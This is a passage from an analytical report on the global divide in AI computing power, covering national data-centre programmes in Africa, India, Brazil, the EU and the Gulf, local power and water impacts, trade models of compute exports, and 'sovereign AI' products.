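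The United States has other powers, since most of the leading developers are American companies and must obey its laws wherever they train their models. The European Union has only about a twentieth of the world's computing power, but it has leverage over developers because they want to sell there. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web (2026) describes these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

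The EU's AI Act, which grants these powers, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. European authority is therefore weakest during training, when a government that hosts the chips could intervene.

The EU thus shows that a state can govern AI without a lot of compute, though hosting training would let it act earlier. Kenya is less likely to manage this, because it has neither the compute nor a market that OpenAI would change its plans for.

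### The comparison with oil

Lehdonvirta told the Times that "compute producers" could gain the kind of outsized influence oil producers have had, because they control access to a critical resource. The history that Yew and colleagues trace suggests that who gains this influence depends on who counts as a producer.

In the first half of the 20th century, American and British companies held exclusive rights to the oil-producing land in several Middle Eastern countries. Yew and colleagues quote a historian's remark that the only Iraqi thing about the Iraq Petroleum Company was where the oil was. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company used complicated formulas to calculate the government's royalties, which helped it keep control of the profits through repeated disputes.

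In a 1962 resolution, the United Nations declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and in the 1970s new contracts replaced the old concessions. But governments often remained dependent on foreign companies. They had little ability to inspect the companies' operations, and the companies had mostly trained local workers to operate particular machines, while research and engineering stayed abroad.

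Oil gave the countries that had it limited influence until their governments gained control of the business. A country that hosts an American company's data center is in roughly the position Iraq was in when foreign companies held its oil concessions. The comparison between computing power and oil doesn't fit most of the 32 countries in the article's count. It fits the United States and China, whose companies run the hubs, and it fits the United States best because American companies also design most of the chips.

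The comparison with oil may even overstate the hosts' bargaining power. Yew and colleagues point out that oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas AI companies present their product as something any country can produce. A host that asks for too much can lose the project to a neighbor. Seizing a data center would also gain a government less than seizing an oil field. An oil field can produce for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, and the government would have to buy replacements from the suppliers it had just alarmed.

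### Data, electricity and money

Some of the problems Satariano and Mozur attribute to a lack of compute also have other causes. The clearest case is the weakness of AI models in African languages. More GPUs in Nairobi would let Qhala train faster, but they wouldn't supply written text in languages that people mostly speak. Yew and colleagues note that SEA-LION, a model developed by Singapore's government, reportedly outperforms leading companies' models on Indonesian languages. Singapore has its own hubs, so compute surely helped, but the American companies, which had less reason to care about those languages, did worse with far more compute.

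Good data also requires paying speakers to rank translations and correct a model's answers. Scale AI, which supplies this labor to AI developers, paid $21.55 an hour for German and $1.43 for Telugu, a major Indian language. For a small company working on a neglected language, paying speakers could be a better use of money than buying a GPU, since the price of one GPU would cover more than a thousand hours of this work even at the German rate.

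Brad Smith of Microsoft pointed out that electricity is another limit. Money probably explains more of Kenya's position than American trade rules do, because Washington never enforced the ranking that left Kenya out. The operator of a data center in Nairobi would have to pay world prices for GPUs and pass the cost on to customers. Kate Kallot, a former Nvidia executive who founded Amini, another Kenyan start-up, told the reporters that a company without "the resources for compute" can't go anywhere. A local data center would help such a company only if the company could afford to rent computing power there.

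## What countries gain and lose by building data centers

Satariano and Mozur ended their 2025 article by describing attempts to catch up: an African company's plan to build data centers, and public programs in India, Brazil and the European Union. By late 2026, the African company and India had chips in use, while Europe's largest planned sites were still out to tender.

### Where the building plans stand

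Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, had a $500 million plan in 2025 for five AI data centers across Africa and expected to open the first that summer. But in March 2026 it was still deploying its South African site, with Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco to follow, according to its announcement *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*. By November it had launched a site with 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*) and another in Egypt with Vodafone (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*).

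Cassava's plan has grown to 12,000 GPUs in five countries at a cost of $720 million, according to *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Cassava is also trying to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for Nvidia chips, and that its Cape Town site is already full, according to Popa's *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (2026).

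Cassava told the Times that its five sites would meet only 10 to 20 percent of the region's demand for AI, and that at least 3,000 start-ups were interested. The Cape Town site is full, which is consistent with that forecast but doesn't confirm the percentage. Boyd Chislett, a Cassava executive, told a conference in November that 2,000 GPUs were "not enough" and that Africa would need more than 100 megawatts just to run 40,000. By comparison, a single building at Abilene has about 50,000 GPUs.

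India has gone further by paying private companies to rent out chips cheaply. Its IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees. It offers start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 GPUs at about 65 rupees an hour, well under one U.S. dollar, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million hours of GPU time, as well as 20 proposals for Indian AI models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

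Those 9.3 million hours would keep 38,000 GPUs busy for only about ten days. The teams building the 20 models may have separate allotments, so the real use could be much higher. Still, the suppliers are likely to offer capacity to foreign companies, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Two weeks later, the same newspaper reported in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that Indian developers were struggling to get chips, memory and power, so a large national pool does not guarantee that the people it was meant for can use it.

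Sahdev argues that India is wrong to subsidize computing power, which takes more than 40 percent of the mission's budget, because it gets cheaper every year without public help and the chips are outdated within a few years. He would spend more on data in India's many languages, which foreign companies have little reason to collect. The shortage weakens his case in the short term, because lower prices later don't help a start-up that can't get a GPU this year. His point about data is stronger, given how little Telugu speakers earn for this kind of work.

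Brazil pledged $4 billion for AI projects under a plan that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva proposed in 2024, when he asked, "Why not have our own?" Brazil has since offered tax breaks to attract data centers and is among the developing countries that receive the most foreign investment in them. That investment is separate from Lula's $4 billion and may work against his aim, since the American export rule of November 2026 favors American operators in Brazil over Brazilian ones.

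In February 2025 the European Union outlined plans to invest €200 billion in AI, including new data centers. In July 2026 it opened bidding for the largest of these, called "gigafactories." The EU plans up to seven, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). They would more than double the computing power of the EU's 19 existing public AI data centers, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), an Associated Press report published by BNN Bloomberg.

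The budget is €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Most of it is not guaranteed, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The EU has committed only about €1 billion, and further EU money depends on its next long-term budget. Public bodies will also buy computing time from the finished sites, which gives investors some assurance of customers.

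The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The EU's supercomputing body has extended the original November 12 deadline for bids, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists December 3, 2026 and February 4, 2027. If the EU builds all seven sites at the minimum size, they will have 600,000 chips in total, roughly one and a half times the 400,000 or so that Abilene already has. Europe would reach that total a year and a half later, though probably with faster chips.

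The chips in the EU's AI gigafactories will still be American. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure them, according to CDE Almería's *EU Launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. This fits Satariano and Mozur's judgment that closing the divide would probably require American or Chinese help.

### Hosting for foreign customers in the Gulf

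The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy that Kenya lacks. They are building some of the largest data centers outside the United States and China, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump signed deals giving both countries more access to American chips.

Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is the first site of OpenAI's Stargate program outside the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that in early 2028 the site will have computing power equal to about 2 million H100s, twice as much as Abilene, at a cost of $37.9 billion. The chips probably belong to G42, an Emirati company, and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to open in December 2026, but based this on a satellite image from November 2025 and progress at a similar site nearby.

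Reported export agreements suggest that G42, its American partner Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At Abilene, each chip has about the computing power of two and a half H100s. At that ratio, a year's allowance would roughly fill the first two buildings, and the whole site would need about 800,000 chips. Newer chips will reduce that number, but Washington can still slow the project by withholding export permits, even if the Emiratis build quickly.

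The Emirates therefore control the land and probably own the machines, but they need American permission to expand and an American customer to pay for it. They could in principle shut OpenAI out, but they would lose their main customer and probably their future chips.

Saudi Arabia is also building mostly for foreigners. Its sovereign wealth fund controls Humain, an AI company the kingdom set up in May 2025. That August, Semafor reported that only about 1 percent of Humain's customers for AI processing were Saudi, and that its growth depended on American approval to buy chips. The Times later described a planned $5 billion data center near the Red Sea for developers as far away as Europe, and another on the opposite coast for Asia and Africa. The Star's *Saudis chase AI crown*, a reprint of that article, notes that the kingdom was working with American and Chinese companies.

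In one of the largest deals, Humain will supply the American start-up Together AI with 120,000 chips and 250 megawatts of power. Together AI expects about $5 billion a year in business from the site, according to Business Report's *The data center crunch is pushing AI companies to look abroad*, a summary of a 2026 Times story. Humain will earn money, but much of the value will go to Together AI, which sells the finished service.

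Humain plans to build 6 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2034 at an estimated cost of $77 billion. That is about $13 billion per gigawatt, a third of Epoch AI's figure for Stargate UAE. The estimate therefore probably leaves out most of the chips, which Saudi Arabia can't produce and will have to keep replacing.

War is another risk. Popa says data centers in the Gulf became targets during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, and suggests that Gulf investors may now see Africa as a way to spread their risk. Cassava is negotiating with some of those investors. Humain says it has made up the time it lost, but its customers may still want a second site elsewhere because a data center can't be moved when a war starts.

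Other countries should check who will use a data center before they count its computing power as their own. OpenAI has proposed a $25 billion "Stargate Argentina," which would give Argentina far more computing power than it has now. But if OpenAI uses all of it, as it probably will in Abu Dhabi, Wolovick's students will be no better off.

### Who pays for the power and water

People who live near a data center can suffer harms that its owner and customers don't. In an October 2025 investigation for the Times, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Fury Mounts over a global AI frenzy and energy consumption*, Mozur, Satariano and Emiliano Rodríguez Mega reported that data centers had caused or worsened disruptions in Mexico and more than a dozen other countries.

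In Querétaro, in central Mexico, more than a dozen residents of poor towns reported longer water shortages and more blackouts after the data centers arrived. Dulce María Nicolás, who runs a shop in the village of Las Cenizas, twice had to throw out the food in her refrigerator during the summer of 2025. She blamed Microsoft because the problems began after its complex opened.

Microsoft said it had looked and "found no indication" that its data centers had contributed to blackouts or water shortages. It said the complex used little water and at most 12.6 megawatts of electricity. Mexico's national power company blamed recent outages on lightning and on animals running into equipment. The reporters cautioned that it is hard to link any one data center directly to local shortages.

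The residents' evidence is mainly about timing, which can't separate Microsoft's effect from that of an already weak grid. Microsoft's complex draws about 1 percent as much power as the Abilene site. But Amazon and Google also built in the area, many of Mexico's 110 data centers are in Querétaro, and Microsoft's denial covers only its own sites. Alejandro Sterling, the regional official in charge of attracting the industry, admitted that "our capacity has been overdrawn." He called the interruptions "happy problems" for the area's development, but not for the people who suffer them.

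The evidence is firmer in Ireland, where data centers use more than 20 percent of the country's electricity and the authorities have limited new ones around Dublin because of a "significant risk" to the power supply. In Chile, where the reporters found aquifers in danger of depletion, Google withdrew a plan for a data center after protests. A government that can refuse or limit projects can reduce these strains on power and water. But many governments offered cheap land and tax breaks and asked for little disclosure, and companies often built through subsidiaries that hid their involvement.

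Building a separate power supply doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Awonusi (2026) warns in *The grid inside the grid* that electricity deals for Africa's new AI sites could create private islands of reliable power inside public systems. In South Africa, where Cassava has its first site, blackouts have long been routine.

### Why cheap electricity is rarely enough

Many energy-rich countries hope to sell computing power the way others sell oil or aluminum. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, tested the idea with a trade model covering 85 countries. The model compares countries by the cost of producing an hour of computing and delivering it to a foreign buyer. Network delay makes the service less valuable, and distrust between two countries acts like a surcharge, which Lokshin calls a sovereignty premium.

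Production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. The chips and other hardware make up about 90 percent of the cost and have the same price everywhere, so even very cheap electricity saves little. Suppose a German company can rent a GPU at home for $2.00 an hour, and a provider in a distant country charges 15 percent less, or $1.70. If the company adds 20 percent to the foreign price to account for risk, that price becomes $2.04, and the company rents at home.

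Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centers and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil, which attract the most foreign investment in data centers among developing countries, are in the middle of the cost ranking. When Lokshin added distrust between governments to the model, developing countries lost nearly all their potential exports to rich countries.

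Borrowing costs make matters worse. If a local operator has to pay investors 10 percentage points more than a large American cloud company does, each GPU hour costs about $0.29 more, which is about four times the gap in electricity costs across the 20 cheapest producers. This extra cost helps explain why Cassava is looking for American and Middle Eastern investors, even though relying on them creates another form of dependence.

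Speed matters most to a data center's returns in the Carnegie Endowment's model. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimated those returns in different countries based on construction, equipment, taxes, revenue and the time it takes to start operating. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its value, which is more than a doubling of its electricity price would cost. This would explain why OpenAI and its partners are willing to burn gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection.

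The United States and the Emirates lead Carnegie's ranking, largely because major projects move fastest there, and Germany comes last. India is fifth but would rise to second if it could build a year faster. If war delayed projects in the Emirates by a year and a half, the country would fall to fourth. The EU's gigafactories face both slow grid connections and expensive electricity, which can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. The model suggests that the slow connections could hurt them more.

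In both models, chips account for most of the cost, and cheap electricity gives a country only a small advantage. The models differ on what matters most because Carnegie examines where an investor would earn the most, while Lokshin examines whether a country could sell computing power to buyers abroad. Building quickly helps a country get data centers, and foreign customers are more likely to use them if they trust the country. Germany has that trust but builds slowly, while the United Arab Emirates builds quickly and has an American customer and American export approval, which make up for some of the trust it might otherwise lack.

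The recommendations also overlap, since Lokshin's idea of trust includes stable regulation and reliable power contracts, which would speed up construction too. Neither model is a reason not to give a university in Córdoba a few hundred GPUs, because a university doesn't need to win customers from other countries.

### What "sovereign" products change

Governments that want control over their AI systems can now choose from many products sold under the label "AI sovereignty." In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and smaller companies. They found that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies that sell them.

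Some products change much more than others. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it can't read their data, but it still runs the machines and is subject to American law. In France, S3NS runs a cloud with Google's technology, and Bleu runs one with Microsoft's. A French operator offers better protection against American warrants, although the software remains American. The strictest option is a cloud with no connection to the supplier's global network, which could keep running if the supplier cut the customer off. Governments use these mainly for defense and intelligence, and Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated they are.

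Nvidia sells complete "AI factories," often to national telephone companies. By June 2026, it had led or supported them in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue. These sites have given some local developers their first access to GPUs. But a country that builds everything on Nvidia's chips and software would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to a competitor.

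OpenAI's partner countries can use its models and adapt them to local needs, but they don't own the models and can't inspect or change the underlying system. They also depend on OpenAI's business plans, and the company has already shelved its Stargate project in Britain. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have given money to the Stanford institute that published the review. The review's main finding is unwelcome to those companies, so their funding is little reason to doubt it.

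### Building, bargaining or downloading

The best argument for building data centers at home is that a country can decide how to use the machines it controls. Cassava could reserve GPUs for African start-ups, and a government could keep hospitals running during a dispute with a foreign supplier. Export controls can stop new shipments of chips, but installed chips will usually keep working. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) add in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that countries can benefit from AI that fits local languages and laws, but they warn that public money may go into data centers that few people use.

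This report for Brookings proposes "managed interdependence," which means spreading purchases among several suppliers. Almost no country can control every part of AI, from minerals and electricity to chips, data and skilled workers. A government that can move its systems to another provider can negotiate from a strong position without owning a data center. It can also get computing power years before a national project would open.

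This works best for countries that suppliers compete over, such as Egypt. A small, poor country may attract only one serious offer. Choosing between Microsoft and Google also doesn't protect a country from American law. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings and would benefit if governments kept buying from them. But the claim that full independence is out of reach doesn't depend on trusting them, since even the United States relies on Taiwan for its chips.

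Downloadable models are a cheaper way for countries to gain some control. Anyone can run them on their own machines, examine them and adapt them without the developer's permission. The leading ones are only months behind the best closed models, which companies don't release for download.

A country that uses such a model avoids most of the cost of training. Qhala could download a model and train it further on Swahili instead of building one from scratch. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, most companies that make models for local languages already do this, usually with American models.

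Someone still has to supply the chips to run the model, and a service with millions of users needs a lot of them. Future versions also depend on foreign developers, who could stop releasing their models. A country would then lose access to improvements, but it could keep using copies that had already been downloaded.
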